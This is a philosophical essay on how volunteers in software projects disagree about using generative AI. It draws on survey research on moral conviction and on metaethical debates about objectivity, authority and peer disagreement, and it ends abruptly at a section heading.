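Suppose an illustrator opposes AI art because companies trained the models on her work without permission. Researchers ask her in a survey whether she would still object if AI art proved safe and beneficial. She says yes, because nobody asked her permission in the imagined case either. The researchers would count her as consequence-insensitive because benefits would not change her mind, but she might still drop her objection if a company trained a model only on licensed pictures.

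When asked about an AI product that has "proved safe", someone who thinks AI companies routinely hide harms may find it hard to imagine and answer about the product she expects instead. People also exaggerate how firmly they hold their values. In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, Baron and Leshner (2000) studied people who said they would never trade some value against anything else. Many accepted a trade-off once they considered cases in which the harm was very small or unlikely and the benefit was large.

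The behavioural task is better evidence than the survey answers because participants lost something by avoiding AI. However, it measured only reluctance. Participants still used AI a good deal after the 42% reduction, and the task did not offer them a model without the features they objected to.

Mun and colleagues asked people whether developers should build a system, then had them complete a sentence about what would reverse their decision, such as "should be developed if". Just over half of the conditions concerned how well the system worked, and 42% concerned its effects on society. Hardly anyone replied that nothing would change their mind, but the form asked for a condition, and a person who has none may write one anyway. This survey therefore probably understates fixed opposition, while a question about an AI that is safe and beneficial probably overstates it.

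A better test would change the facts one at a time. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of attitudes to military AI in nine countries, measured principled opposition to autonomous weapons using statements such as the claim that their use is morally unacceptable. The paper notes that these statements are poorly suited to finding opposition that depends on outcomes. To find it, a survey would need questions that explicitly vary factors such as performance, legality and harm to civilians. A software project could similarly ask its members whether they would accept a model trained on licensed code, one that ran on clean electricity, or one that demonstrably saved reviewers time. Someone who said no to all three would be much more likely to have a fixed view than someone who said no to "safe and beneficial" AI.

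A fixed view can be reasonable. Most people would still oppose slavery if an economist showed that it raised output, and few would call them closed-minded. In her later essay *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (2026), Oldemburgo de Mello grants that an absolute moral objection to AI could be reasonable and asks whether it is.

### Predictable averages and divided people

Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues found that people's opposition was general, whereas Eriksson and colleagues found that acceptance depends heavily on the application. Eriksson's team gave each of 589 American adults 12 descriptions of ways to use or treat AI, drawn from a list of 100. Participants marked whether each one was risky, created a benefit, was dishonest, was unnatural, or reduced accountability, then rated how acceptable it was from 1 to 7.

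Average ratings ranged from 1.31, for letting an AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, to 6.01, for thanking an AI assistant. The researchers predicted each application's average from how often people ticked the five qualities, using a model fitted to the other 99 applications. These predictions accounted for 91.4% of the variance in the average ratings. Predictions using only risk and benefit accounted for 69.6%, so people don't seem to judge AI by weighing harms and benefits alone.

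The 91.4% figure describes differences between applications, not between people, so it does not show that Americans largely agree about AI. Suppose half of a group rates an application 7 and the other half rates it 3. A model that predicts 5 matches the application's average rating exactly but is wrong by two points about every person in the group.

Systematic differences between applications accounted for only 36.7% of the variance in the individual ratings that Eriksson and colleagues analyzed. The other 63.3% came from differences between people, individuals' particular reactions to specific applications, and chance. The model predicts 91.4% of the variance between applications, so the average perceptions it uses can account for only about a third of the variation in individual ratings (0.914 × 0.367 ≈ 0.34). The remaining variation is large enough that two members of the same project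 could disagree completely. It also helps reconcile the two studies, because one person can be more opposed than another to every application on a list even though both rank AI-launched missiles below AI-written emails.

The 91.4% may also be partly circular, because people who dislike an application may rate its qualities unfavorably to match. To check this, the researchers averaged the perceptions of people who found an application acceptable with those of people who found it unacceptable, giving both groups equal weight. The five qualities then predicted 46.6% of the variance, which is still substantial but much lower.

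In the same check, supporters and opponents largely agreed about which applications were riskier than others (a correlation of 0.69), but barely agreed about which ones created benefits (0.20). If this also holds for AI in software, members may agree more about the tools' dangers than about their benefits. However, none of the 100 applications involved writing code or concerned the use of copyrighted work in training.

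### Rules and consequences in people's reasons

Mun and colleagues studied how people defend their judgements about AI. Each participant considered five systems, designed either to do a professional's job or to help with personal health, and explained each answer in writing. The researchers used an OpenAI model to sort the explanations and checked its sorting against 100 explanations that people had classified. Some explanations weighed costs and benefits, such as by saying that a system would give more people access to medical advice. Others appealed to a rule or to the value of the act itself, as when a participant wrote that "human interaction is better".

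About 84% of answers favoured building the personal systems, and 59% favoured building the professional ones. An AI primary school teacher had the least support, at 38%, and the highest share of explanations that used rule-based reasoning, at 30%. The IT support specialist had 83% support, and 91% of the explanations about it weighed costs and benefits.

Rule-based reasoning was generally associated with rejection, but we can't tell from the study which came first. People may reject an AI teacher because they hold a rule about human contact, or they may dislike the idea and then look for a rule that supports it. People also naturally defend a new product by its costs and benefits, since few hold a principle that requires an AI nutrition planner to exist. The two sides in a project's debate may therefore be giving different kinds of reasons. For example, proving that AI saves 10 hours a week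 doesn't address a member's belief that contributors have a duty to write to each other in their own words.

### Whether people treat moral claims as objective

A contributor who believes that using an LLM is wrong may see this as an objective fact (one that is true whatever anyone thinks) that her opponents have missed, or as a value that they don't share. Philosophers disagree about which view is correct, and psychologists have studied which one people hold.

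Goodwin and Darley (2008), in *The Psychology of Meta-Ethics*, asked students whether statements about scientific facts, morality, conventions and tastes were true, false or matters of opinion. The students also learned that someone else disagreed with them, and said whether that person was mistaken or whether possibly neither of them was. On average, they treated moral claims almost like factual ones and quite unlike tastes, but their answers varied widely between moral issues. They were confident that there was a fact of the matter about robbery or shooting into a crowd, but much less so about abortion, assisted suicide or stem cell research, even when they held strong views on those issues.

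Goodwin and Darley found part of the explanation in a 2012 follow-up study. People regarded a moral belief as more objective when they thought others shared it, and when it condemned a bad act rather than praised a good one. Generative AI is as contested as the issues people treated as less objective. But contributors whose friends and colleagues all condemn it may see a consensus and feel they are stating a fact, while those whose colleagues all use it may be just as sure there is nothing to condemn.

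Pölzler and Wright (2020) challenged this line of research in *Anti-Realist Pluralism*. A person who says that neither side is mistaken about abortion could mean that there is no fact of the matter, that both sides have good grounds for their beliefs, or that she doesn't want to call a stranger wrong. Earlier questionnaires also left out some positions that philosophers take seriously, such as the view that moral statements express attitudes and are neither true nor false. Pölzler and Wright explained the options to their participants, tested whether they had understood, and measured their views in several ways. Most participants favoured answers implying that morality is not objective, though they did not settle on any one alternative.

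People may talk about morality one way when judging a robber and another way when asked to reflect on what morality is, so the two sets of findings don't quite contradict each other. But together they make it unsafe to assume that everyone who calls AI use wrong is claiming to have discovered a fact. Some are, while others would say on reflection that they are defending values they hold dear. Participants in both studies were mostly Americans, and neither study asked about AI.

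### Tolerance, procedures and unwelcome results

Goodwin and Darley's participants were less open to disagreement about the beliefs they considered objective, and thought worse of the character of people who disagreed. Jennifer Wright and colleagues found something similar in *The Cognitive Mechanisms of Intolerance* (2014), where participants decided for themselves which issues were moral. Participants were least tolerant of disagreement about moral issues they thought had an objectively correct answer. These are correlations, so people who already dislike their opponents may become surer that the issue has a correct answer.

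Linda Skitka and colleagues study moral conviction, which they usually measure by asking people how far their position on an issue reflects their core beliefs about right and wrong. Moral conviction differs from consequence insensitivity, because a contributor who opposes LLMs over their climate impact may hold that view with great conviction and still give it up if the emissions disappeared. Supporters of LLMs can have moral convictions too, for example about disabled people's access to a project.

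Skitka, Bauman and Sargis (2005), in *Moral Conviction*, compared moral convictions with attitudes that were equally strong but not moral. People with strong moral convictions were less willing to have someone who disagreed with them as a friend, or even as the owner of a shop they used. They also placed their chairs further away from someone they believed held the opposite view. In another study, small groups had to work out a procedure for deciding a controversial issue, such as abortion or the death penalty. When members disagreed about an issue they saw as moral, they cooperated less and had more difficulty devising a procedure. This suggests that the middle of a dispute over AI is a bad time to design voting rules, though groups that already have a constitution, like Debian, don't have to start from nothing.

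Even a procedure that everyone accepts beforehand may not lead them to accept the outcome. Skitka and Mullen (2002) studied Americans' reactions to the case of Elián González, a young Cuban boy whose relatives in Miami wanted to keep him in the United States while his father wanted him back in Cuba. They surveyed people before and after federal agents seized the boy, and again after he returned to Cuba. People with a strong moral conviction about where he belonged judged the outcome mainly by whether it was the one they wanted, and how fair they had considered the procedure beforehand made little difference. *Limits on Legitimacy* (Skitka, Bauman and Lytle, 2009) found a similar pattern in reactions to the US Supreme Court's ruling on Oregon's assisted suicide law. People with stronger moral convictions on the issue trusted the Court less to decide it, and those who disliked the ruling were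 less willing to accept it.

Resistance to changing a moral view isn't always a fault. If a community could talk every member out of their objections, no one would be left to notice its serious mistakes. Aramovich, Lytle and Skitka (2012) put people who opposed torture into what seemed to be a discussion with a majority who supported it. Those with stronger moral convictions were less likely to give in.

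In *Does Moral Conviction Really Override Concerns about Procedural Justice?*, Napier and Tyler (2008) re-examined the evidence from Skitka's group and argued that people with strong moral convictions still respond to how fairly an authority behaves, although the outcome matters to them too. Skitka and Mullen disputed this reading. Nearly all of this research concerns national controversies such as abortion and assisted suicide. People on the losing side of these can't easily leave the country, but a volunteer who loses a vote on AI can stop contributing immediately, so a project may have less time than a government to show that its decision was fair.

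## Whether moral judgements can be objective

A volunteer who loses a vote on AI may feel that the project voted against a moral fact, so its decision does not bind her. Another may feel that ethics is subjective, so the project had no right to impose anyone's opinion on him. Both draw a conclusion about what the project may do from a theory about what morality is, but either theory could be true and the conclusion drawn from it false.

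### Three senses of "objective"

People who call a moral judgement objective often mean that it is true regardless of what anyone thinks. On this view, slavery was wrong even where everybody approved of it, just as the Earth was very old even when everybody thought it was young.

People who call a moral judgement objective may instead mean that it can be justified by standards people share. Two Wikipedia editors who disagree about most things can agree that an article with invented references breaks the site's rule on verifiable sources. Their agreement depends on the site having that rule, which an encyclopaedia of folk tales might not need. The philosopher J. L. Mackie warned in *Ethics* (1977) that "intersubjectivity is not objectivity", because people could all value the same thing even if valuing is only something people do.

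"Objective" can also mean impartial. An impartial judge applies the same test to a friend's patch, a stranger's and her own. Mackie thought impartiality fell short of objective truth too. A person might apply a judgement to every similar case, including those where it counts against him, and still regard it as only his own approval or disapproval.

An illustrator who has lost commissions to image generators isn't impartial about them, but she may be right, so showing that a ban's author is biased doesn't show that the ban is wrong. A committee with nothing at stake may apply its project's standards faithfully and still reach a false conclusion because the standards are bad. Showing that a ban follows from a project's founding documents therefore doesn't show that people outside the project are wrong to use AI.

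### What five theories make of one sentence

Suppose Ana tells another contributor, Ben, "It is wrong to use a model trained without consent", and Ben denies it. Which of them is right is a question for ethics, while metaethics concerns what kind of claim Ana has made and whether anything could make it true.

| Theory | What Ana's sentence does | Can it be true? | What divides Ana and Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
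| Realism | Reports a moral fact | Yes, whatever anyone thinks | One of them is mistaken about the fact |
| Error theory | Tries to report a moral fact | No, because there are none | Ana is mistaken, and so is Ben if he thinks people have a moral right to use the model |
| Expressivism | Expresses disapproval of using the model | Not in the way a factual report can | Their attitudes conflict |
| Relativism | Reports what certain moral standards forbid | Yes, relative to those standards | A matter of fact if they share standards, and otherwise perhaps only a difference of standards |
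| Constructivism | Reports what a suitable procedure of reasoning would forbid | Yes, if the procedure would forbid it | They expect the procedure to give different answers |

According to *Realism, Moral* (Sayre-McCord, 2013), moral realists claim that people who make moral judgements are trying to report facts, and that some of those reports are true. A realist can still side with Ben. *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?* (Enoch, 2008) adds that realism requires only some moral truths to be objective, so a realist might even think that the dispute over training data has no definite answer. Realists disagree about what moral facts are. Naturalists think they are ordinary facts about the world, perhaps about what helps people to flourish, while non-naturalists such as Enoch think they are facts of their own kind.

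Error theorists, of whom Mackie is the best known, agree with realists that Ana is trying to state an objective moral fact. They think she fails because there are no such facts, just as someone who accuses a neighbour of witchcraft fails because there are no witches.

Expressivists think that when Ana says using the model is wrong, she is expressing disapproval rather than reporting a fact. This explains well why her dispute with Ben matters in practice, since a project can't satisfy both her wish to keep AI-written code out and his wish to submit it. It is harder to explain what "wrong" means in a conditional sentence such as "If using the model is wrong, reviewing patches written with it is wrong too", because Ben could say this without disapproving of anything.

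According to the simplest kind of relativism, Ana is only saying that she herself disapproves of using the model. But then Ben doesn't contradict her by saying that he doesn't disapprove, and they only seem to disagree. *Moral Disagreement* (2021), Folke Tersman's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, surveys relativists' attempts to avoid this result. One attempt interprets moral claims as referring to a group's standards, so that Ana and Ben do disagree if they share those standards. The relativist must then say which group counts, since Ana may belong to several with different standards, as a Debian developer, a Catholic, a Brazilian and a Google employee.

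Constructivists think moral claims can be true, and that a procedure of reasoning or agreement makes them true. For example, Ana might be right if people who didn't know whether they would be authors, programmers or neither would agree to forbid such models. This ties moral truth to impartiality, which an actual vote at Debian doesn't ensure because the voters know whether they use LLMs.

Except for error theory, which rules out Ana's claim, none of these theories says whether using the model is wrong.

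### The argument from disagreement

Many people doubt realism because moral disagreement is so common. Mackie turned this doubt into what he called the argument from relativity. He thought people generally approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, rather than the other way round, and that much of morality follows this pattern. Enoch reconstructs the argument roughly as follows:

1. People disagree deeply and widely about morality, both between societies and within them.
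2. The best explanation is that moral opinions reflect people's cultures and ways of life, not a more or less accurate perception of objective moral facts.
3. So moral opinions reflect cultures and ways of life, not objective moral facts.

The conclusion is about opinions, so moral facts might still exist without influencing them. Tersman notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that people who approve of monogamy because they practise it could be right or wrong to approve. An opponent of realism therefore needs another premise, such as Gilbert Harman's claim that we shouldn't believe in moral facts if we can explain everything we observe without them. Still, most realists question the premises rather than accept the conclusion, because moral facts that nobody can detect would be no use to Ana or Ben.

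**Much disagreement is factual.** Two people who want to save as many lives as possible may disagree about the death penalty only because they disagree about whether it deters murder. Contributors who disagree about an AI ban may similarly disagree about how many hours reviewers lose. But Enoch, although a realist, finds it overwhelmingly unlikely that all moral disagreement is factual. For example, teaching a Nazi about the physiology of pain wouldn't turn him into a supporter of human rights.

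Tersman describes a well-known attempt to find a purely moral disagreement. The psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett studied why some kinds of violence are more common among white people in the American South than in the North. They attributed the difference to a "culture of honor" that permits harsh responses to minor insults. Many early Southern settlers came from herding communities, where a reputation for retaliation helped deter cattle thieves. John Doris and colleagues argue that Northerners and Southerners could plausibly still disagree about such responses even if both knew all the relevant facts. They admit that this is tentative, since the two groups might come to agree if they examined their moral beliefs more systematically.

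**Some disagreement comes from bias or self-interest.** Enoch considers the claim, which he attributes to Peter Singer and Peter Unger, that people should give almost all their money to famine relief. Even if the claim is true, it is easy to see why so few people believe it. If they did, they would have to give up nearly everything they own or think of themselves as terrible people. Mathematicians seldom have this much at stake in a theorem, which helps explain why they disagree less.

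Both sides of the AI dispute have interests too. A programmer who saves hours each week with a coding agent has a motive to find Ana's objection weak, while an illustrator who loses work has a motive to find it strong. But Mackie would expect the same pattern, since using an agent every day is a way of life. Eriksson and colleagues found a weak correlation between using AI and accepting it, which fits either explanation. Self-interest explains some people's views better than others'. In the experiment by Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, those who moralized AI most gave up help that would have been useful to them.

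People also disagree about objective matters, and scientists can argue for decades about questions that have a correct answer. Mackie replied that scientists disagree because their evidence is inadequate, whereas moral disagreements have a different source. To test this, philosophers ask whether a disagreement is radical, meaning that it would persist even if everyone were well informed, reasoned carefully and had no bias.

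Enoch thinks a realist needn't accept that any moral disagreement is radical. If Joan and John do the same calculation and get different results, we conclude that one of them has made a mistake, even before we find it. A realist can say the same about two people who disagree about whether the state should criminalize a drug. However, Enoch acknowledges that only someone who already believes in moral facts can give this reply. For people who are undecided, the fact that careful, well-informed people still disagree is some evidence against realism.

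The argument from disagreement may undermine itself. Philosophers disagree about realism, and about whether this argument works, at least as stubbornly as people disagree about euthanasia. If stubborn disagreement shows that there is no fact of the matter, then there is no fact about whether the argument succeeds. Tersman thinks its defenders may be able to avoid this problem, because versions of the argument need premises besides the existence of disagreement, and those premises may hold for ethics but not for philosophy in general.

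Enoch concludes that disagreement in itself has almost no weight against moral realism. Tersman finds problems in every version of the argument from disagreement but thinks hasty dismissals of it are often just as dubious. He also thinks disagreement might strengthen other arguments against realism, such as the argument that evolution would have given people much the same moral beliefs whether or not those beliefs were true. Tersman's verdict is fairer, because evidence can make a theory less likely without refuting it.

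The dispute over generative AI adds little to the case for or against objective moral judgements. It became widespread only about four years ago, important facts are unknown, and many of the participants have money or time at stake. It is too early to tell whether the disagreement is radical.

### What philosophers believe

Bourget and Chalmers's *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey* polled 1,785 English-speaking philosophers from around the world on 100 questions. Of the 1,719 who answered the question on metaethics, 62.1% accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 26.1% anti-realism, while 12.7% gave some other answer, according to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*.

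| Position | Accept or lean towards it |
|---|---|
| Naturalist realism | 31.6% |
| Non-naturalism | 26.6% |
| Constructivism | 20.8% |
| Expressivism | 10.6% |
| Error theory | 5.3% |
| Other | 17.9% |

Relativism was not among the choices, so the poll doesn't show how many philosophers accept it.

A poll of philosophers can't settle whether morality is objective, but it does refute the idea that educated people all know it to be subjective. Philosophers know the arguments, so their majority view is some evidence that morality is objective. It is weaker evidence than a majority of chemists would provide on a question about chemistry, because chemists can point to experiments that would have come out differently if they were wrong. Philosophers may also have picked up their views from the same teachers and books, in which case the 62% represents fewer independent judgements than it seems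 to.

The survey had no question about training data, so it doesn't support Ana over Ben. But some of its results are relevant to communities that have to agree on a rule. About 82% of respondents considered abortion permissible in the first trimester under ordinary circumstances, and 75% considered capital punishment impermissible. Both majorities are larger than the majority for realism, so many people who agree about what is wrong must disagree about what makes it wrong. Likewise, Debian's developers don't need to share a metaethics to agree on a policy.

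### Whether subjectivity requires tolerance

People often reason that because ethics is subjective, no one may impose a moral view on anyone else. Bernard Williams (1972), in *Interlude*, called a version of this inference that concerns whole societies "possibly the most absurd view to have been advanced even in moral philosophy".

Williams broke moral relativism down into three claims. The first is that "right" can only mean "right for a given society". The second is that what is right for a society is whatever serves a function in it, such as helping it to survive. The third is that it is therefore wrong for people in one society to condemn or interfere with the values of another. The third claim contradicts the first, because its "wrong" is supposed to apply to everyone. A consistent relativist could say only that interfering is wrong for our own society, and this may not be true. If societies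 have ultimate moral disagreements, they can also disagree about how to treat outsiders.

The same inference fails within a project. Suppose Ben tells Ana that morality is only opinion, so she ought not to impose hers. His "ought not" is also a moral claim, so by his own account it is only an opinion, and Ana can reply that in her opinion she may impose her morality. If "wrong" means "wrong by this project's standards", then a project whose standards call for banning AI does nothing wrong by banning it.

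Ben can still defend tolerance, but he has to argue for it on moral grounds. A realist can believe it is a moral fact that volunteers should choose their own tools. An expressivist can disapprove of people who interfere with that choice, or disapprove of LLMs so strongly that she wants everyone to stop using them. Participants in Goodwin and Darley's study who were less open to disagreement about beliefs they considered objective could become more tolerant and still consider those beliefs objective.

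Enoch discusses the opposite mistake, which is to conclude that there is no moral truth because it would be arrogant to call another culture wrong. The arrogance of a claim may be a good reason not to make it, but it isn't evidence that the claim is false. A Rust maintainer might similarly choose not to lecture colleagues about the climate but still be sure that they are causing harm.

The principle that no one may impose a view is also hard for a shared project to follow. A ban on AI restricts people who want to use it. But if the project accepts AI-written code, a member who objects has to build on that code, and perhaps maintain it, for as long as she stays.

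### Why being right doesn't put someone in charge

Even if realism is true and Ana is right about training without consent, it doesn't follow that she may stop Ben from using the model. Estlund (2007), in *Democratic Authority*, calls this inference the expert/boss fallacy: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know which operation a patient needs, but her right to perform it comes mainly from the patient's consent. Matthias Geiger, who proposed the ban at Debian, could have been correct about every harm he listed and still had no right to delete packages that colleagues wrote with LLMs.

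The principle that whoever is right should decide does not close this gap. People on both sides of a moral dispute think they are right, so both would try to act on the principle, and it offers no way of telling which of them is right. Estlund opens his book with John Stuart Mill's comment on giving more weight to the wiser of two people: "the difficulty is in ascertaining which of the two it is". Estlund uses religion as an example. If people with the true religion ought to rule, they ought to rule even over those who sincerely but mistakenly doubt that it is true. Most people would reject this if they imagined being among the doubters.

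Estlund made the same argument against the economist Bryan Caplan in the online magazine Cato Unbound (2006). Caplan replied there, in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006), that "because I know best", when accurate, seems a much better answer than "because there are more of us". He has a point, since 51 people don't acquire a right to command 49 others merely by outnumbering them. A majority therefore needs some further justification, but it doesn't follow that people who know best can do without one.

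We can believe in moral truth without giving power to whoever claims to have found it, if we separate knowledge from authority. Estlund observes that objective truths about what a society should do seem to give those who know them a special claim to power, which makes the idea of such truths look politically dangerous. Some people prefer to avoid this problem by denying that there are moral truths to know.

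The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron goes further and argues that the debate over moral objectivity is irrelevant to who should decide. Waldron opposes letting courts strike down laws for violating rights. Judges and legislators disagree about rights whether or not there are facts about rights, so the existence of such facts doesn't settle whose judgement should prevail.

Murray (2019), in *Philosophy and Constitutional Theory*, thinks Waldron dismisses metaethics too quickly. One common argument for judicial review is that courts are more likely to reach the right answer. Murray argues that such replies to Waldron lose their force if there are no objectively right answers. Likewise, a project that leaves AI policy to a committee because of the committee's moral insight assumes that there are objectively right moral answers. But the project could also choose the committee for its impartiality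 or its knowledge of the project's own standards, and neither reason requires moral realism.

Truth may matter in another way. Estlund points out that a properly conducted jury trial has moral force even when the verdict is mistaken. A jailer who privately believes a prisoner is innocent shouldn't unlock the cell, and a neighbour who believes an acquitted man is guilty shouldn't punish him. But verdicts have this force partly because trials tend to get things right. A coin toss would be fair to both sides, yet hardly anyone would think it could settle guilt. If this is correct, a project's decision on AI deserves more respect when members have examined the evidence first, and it doesn't lose all its force if they get the ethics wrong.

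### Rules with no moral truth behind them

Many rules bind people even though no moral truth makes them better than the alternatives. The Python programming language's standard style guide recommends indenting code by four spaces, though nobody thinks two would be unjust. If a project has adopted the guide, a contributor who prefers two should still use four or expect the maintainers to send the patch back. The project needs a single convention, and the people responsible for the code have chosen one.

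A realist could object that the style guide does rest on a moral truth, such as that people who join a cooperative project should follow its reasonable rules. Perhaps it does, but that truth is about cooperation rather than indentation, and a rule on AI could rest on the same basis. Rust's policy restricts LLM-written code but states that it is not an official stance on LLMs, so contributors can follow it without believing either that AI is wrong or that it is harmless. People who reject moral realism also follow shared rules, and can criticize those who don't, because they too want the project to work.

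The comparison with a style guide has limits. Changing indentation from two spaces to four takes little effort and requires nobody to act against their conscience. A ban on AI might make it much harder for a disabled contributor to take part, and a rule requiring members to review AI-written code would force some of them to do what they consider wrong. The more a rule burdens the people under it, the weaker the defence that the project had to choose something. The style guide shows that a rule can be binding without a moral truth behind it, but not that every rule on AI is binding in that way.

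### The reply from grave wrongs

A realist may answer that this works for minor matters but not for grave ones. If a project voted to hide spyware in its next release, a member would have no duty to help and could rightly warn users despite the vote. Williams imagines a burglar who finds the owner of the house trying to murder somebody. It would be absurd to say that the burglar must not interfere because he is trespassing. Estlund also accepts such limits. He thinks unjust laws can bind people only up to a point, and that a racial supremacist's objections carry no moral weight.

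This reply is correct, and it means that moral truth can sometimes override a decision that a community had the right to make. But the wrong must be serious, and using force or breaking rules to stop it must do some good. The burglar can save a life, whereas if Ana deletes Ben's patch, the people who wrote the training data get nothing back and the emissions from his prompts are already in the atmosphere. People who consider climate change an emergency may still be right that the industry as a whole does grave harm. But one developer's use of an LLM adds very little to that harm and is far less serious than attempted murder.

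Grave wrongs also more readily justify limiting what a project may demand of its members than letting members control one another. Someone who believes that using an LLM makes her complicit in theft has a strong case for refusing to use one herself, but she needs a further argument to justify stopping Ben from using one.

Members who ask whether the ethics of AI is "objective enough" to support a rule may be asking for something that no project can provide and that a rule doesn't always need. A vote cannot establish that using a model trained without consent is wrong regardless of what anyone thinks. Members can find out whether a proposed ban follows from standards they already share, such as respect for the licences under which other people publish their code. They can also check whether the people proposing it gave equal consideration to illustrators, reviewers and people who rely on AI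 to take part. A ban might pass both tests and still not bind anyone if the people who adopted it had no right to decide for the rest.

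## How disagreement should affect confidence in a moral view

Ana can be sure that there is a right answer about LLMs and still wonder whether she has found it. Ben, who is careful and well informed, disagrees with her. Even if their disagreement is no evidence against moral truth, it may be evidence that Ana is mistaken. Philosophers who study this problem usually start with epistemic peers, people who are equally well informed and capable on a question. As Matheson explains in *Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence*, this makes them equally likely to be right.

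### Meeting halfway or holding firm

Suppose Ana and Ben maintain the same project and have read the same policies, energy figures and philosophy. Ana is 90% confident that it is wrong to use an LLM for the project's work, and Ben is 20% confident. Until now, each has considered the other a peer. According to the equal weight view, each should give the other's opinion as much weight as their own. Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, describes a simple version in which both move to the midpoint:

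(90% + 20%) ÷ 2 = 55%

Ana is no longer nearly certain of her view, and Ben now thinks that using an LLM is slightly more likely to be morally wrong than not, although neither has heard a new argument.

Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends the equal weight view with an example about horse racing. Two friends who consider themselves equally good at judging close finishes disagree about which horse won. If one of them could reasonably be 70% confident of being right whenever they disagreed, then after many races she could conclude that she was the better judge without learning a single result, which Elga considers absurd.

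In Elga's own version, how far Ana should move towards Ben's view depends on how likely, before working through the question, she would have thought she was to be right if they disagreed in these circumstances. If she knows that Ben can't think straight in hot weather and that he formed his opinion in a heatwave, she can move less than halfway.

Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, objects that the equal weight view makes the original evidence irrelevant once people have compared opinions. If the evidence supports only 30% confidence in a claim, but two people misread it and arrive at 70% and 90%, the view implies that they can reasonably split the difference and settle on 80%. The same could happen in a project whose members had all misjudged how much energy a prompt uses or how much time AI saves. The view is also awkward for its supporters, who, as Weatherson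 points out, should become less confident in it because many philosophers reject it.

Kelly thinks a reasonable opinion depends both on the original evidence and on what other people concluded from it. If what Ana and Ben read supports 90% confidence, Ana may stay well above 55%, but if it supports 20%, she should change her confidence more than Ben does. This is a moderately steadfast view, meaning that people may sometimes largely keep their opinion when a peer disagrees but can't ignore the peer altogether. Even a mathematician who has found a valid proof should become less sure of it if every colleague who independently checks it declares it unsound. Kelly gives no formula for how much less sure the mathematician should be.

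Kelly is right that averaging can't correct a mistake that everyone has made. But Ana can't apply Kelly's view just by asking herself whether she read the evidence correctly, because Ben would also answer yes. Kelly admits that bad reasoning can feel exactly like good reasoning. Ana and Ben should probably both move somewhat toward each other's view, then go back over the evidence to find where they diverge.

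### Whether opponents are peers

Although the equal weight view seems to require people to give up their opinions on almost every controversial issue, Elga argues that it doesn't, because people rarely count their opponents on such issues as peers. We can judge whether a friend is good at multiplication from her training and past results, without knowing the answer to the problem we disagree about. Elga contrasts this with two friends at opposite ends of politics who disagree about abortion, and also about whether people have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from some terminally ill infants, and how much rights matter in ethics. Each thinks the other is wrong about most of these questions, and so expects the other to be wrong about abortion too.

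Ana and Ben may be in the same position. Suppose Ben also thinks that copyright does more harm than good and that customers bear no responsibility for what companies do. Ana may find him intelligent and honest but still not trust his judgement about LLMs. She could try to set these disputes aside and ask how good his moral judgement is in general. Elga doubts that this question would have an answer, because Ana would have set aside most of what she uses to assess anyone's moral judgement.

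This result is convenient for people who want to ignore their opponents, since the more two people disagree, the less weight either has to give the other's view. Elga replies that everyone should still listen to opposing arguments with an open mind, and that equal weighting applies when a disagreement is shallower. Many disputes within projects are probably shallow in this sense. Two Debian developers might agree about software freedom, copyright and the climate, and disagree only about whether one user's contribution matters. They would then have good reason to move a long way towards each other's view.

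Ana can also treat Ben as a peer on just part of the question. Suppose she has only one objection to LLMs, and it succeeds only if its factual claim, moral principle, weighting and link to the user are all correct. If these four are independent, she has to be about 97.4% sure of each to be 90% sure of the conclusion (0.974⁴ ≈ 0.90). If Ben's doubts reduce her confidence in the factual claim to 70%, her confidence in the conclusion falls to about 65%, even if she ignores his moral views. Someone with several separate objections would lose less confidence.

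### Moral experts and AI experts

Ana and Ben could look for someone better qualified than either of them. The Princeton philosopher Sarah McGrath argued in 2008 that we are in no position to identify such people. Her argument, which Sherman (2014) examines in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*, goes roughly like this:

1. On hotly contested moral questions, we have no more reason to suspect our opponents of error than to suspect ourselves.
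2. If we have no more reason to suspect our opponents of error than ourselves, our belief does not amount to knowledge.
3. So our beliefs about hotly contested moral questions do not amount to knowledge.

The public also argues about global warming, but there we can identify the experts and see that they agree. Moral philosophers have not converged in the same way. In *#13 Sarah McGrath*, an episode of their bioethics podcast, Pierson and Gibert asked McGrath how anyone could recognise a moral expert. She contrasted this with choosing a weather app, which is easy to test by going outside to see whether it is raining. We have to use our own moral judgement to choose between Peter Singer, who judges actions by their consequences, and Christine Korsgaard, who follows Kant. A person with poor judgement is therefore likely to pick the wrong expert.

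In *McGrath on Moral Knowledge*, King (2011) replied that the key premise of McGrath's argument is poorly supported and probably false. For example, abolitionists had good reason to think that money from the slave trade distorted their opponents' judgement. McGrath accepted this example but doubted that either side of any current controversy depends so clearly on bias or bad arguments. Generative AI is unlikely to be such a case, because people on both sides have something to gain or lose.

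However, treating everyone as a peer has troubling results. Sherman suspects that it would make him uncertain whether women should have equal treatment, because so many people around the world reject it. It also would not always make people humbler. Sherman tentatively thinks there is nothing inherently wrong with human cloning, but a large majority of Americans disagree, so treating them as peers would require him to become highly confident that it is wrong. McGrath's argument is a good reason to be less certain about generative AI, but not to trust everyone's judgement equally.

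McGrath herself suggests that past disagreements can show who the better judge is. If Ana has disagreed with a colleague many times and usually come to agree with him after reflection, he is more likely than she is to be right about their next disagreement. Members of long-running projects can look for such colleagues in years of archived arguments.

Members have better reason to trust the people who build AI systems on factual questions than on moral ones, though some may be inclined to trust them on both. McGrath gives the example of a student who accepts a history professor's opinion about which Nazi was the worst, relying on the professor's knowledge of what each one did. It would be stranger for a student who already knew all of this to adopt the professor's moral verdict. Similarly, an AI engineer may know how often a model reproduces code from its training data, and contributors who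 learn this from her can reasonably change their minds about whether using the model is wrong. But her training gives her no special insight into whether authors should have a say in how companies use their work. If she works for an AI company, she also has a stake in the answer.

The same goes for other kinds of expertise. Hausfather, a climate scientist, deserves more deference for his estimate of coding agents' emissions than for his conclusion that abstinence is the wrong response to those emissions. Illustrators know what has happened to their commissions, and reviewers know how long it takes to read a generated patch. Technical expertise therefore justifies deference on the factual parts of an ethical question, which may decide it, but not on the moral principles.

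### Deciding while still unsure

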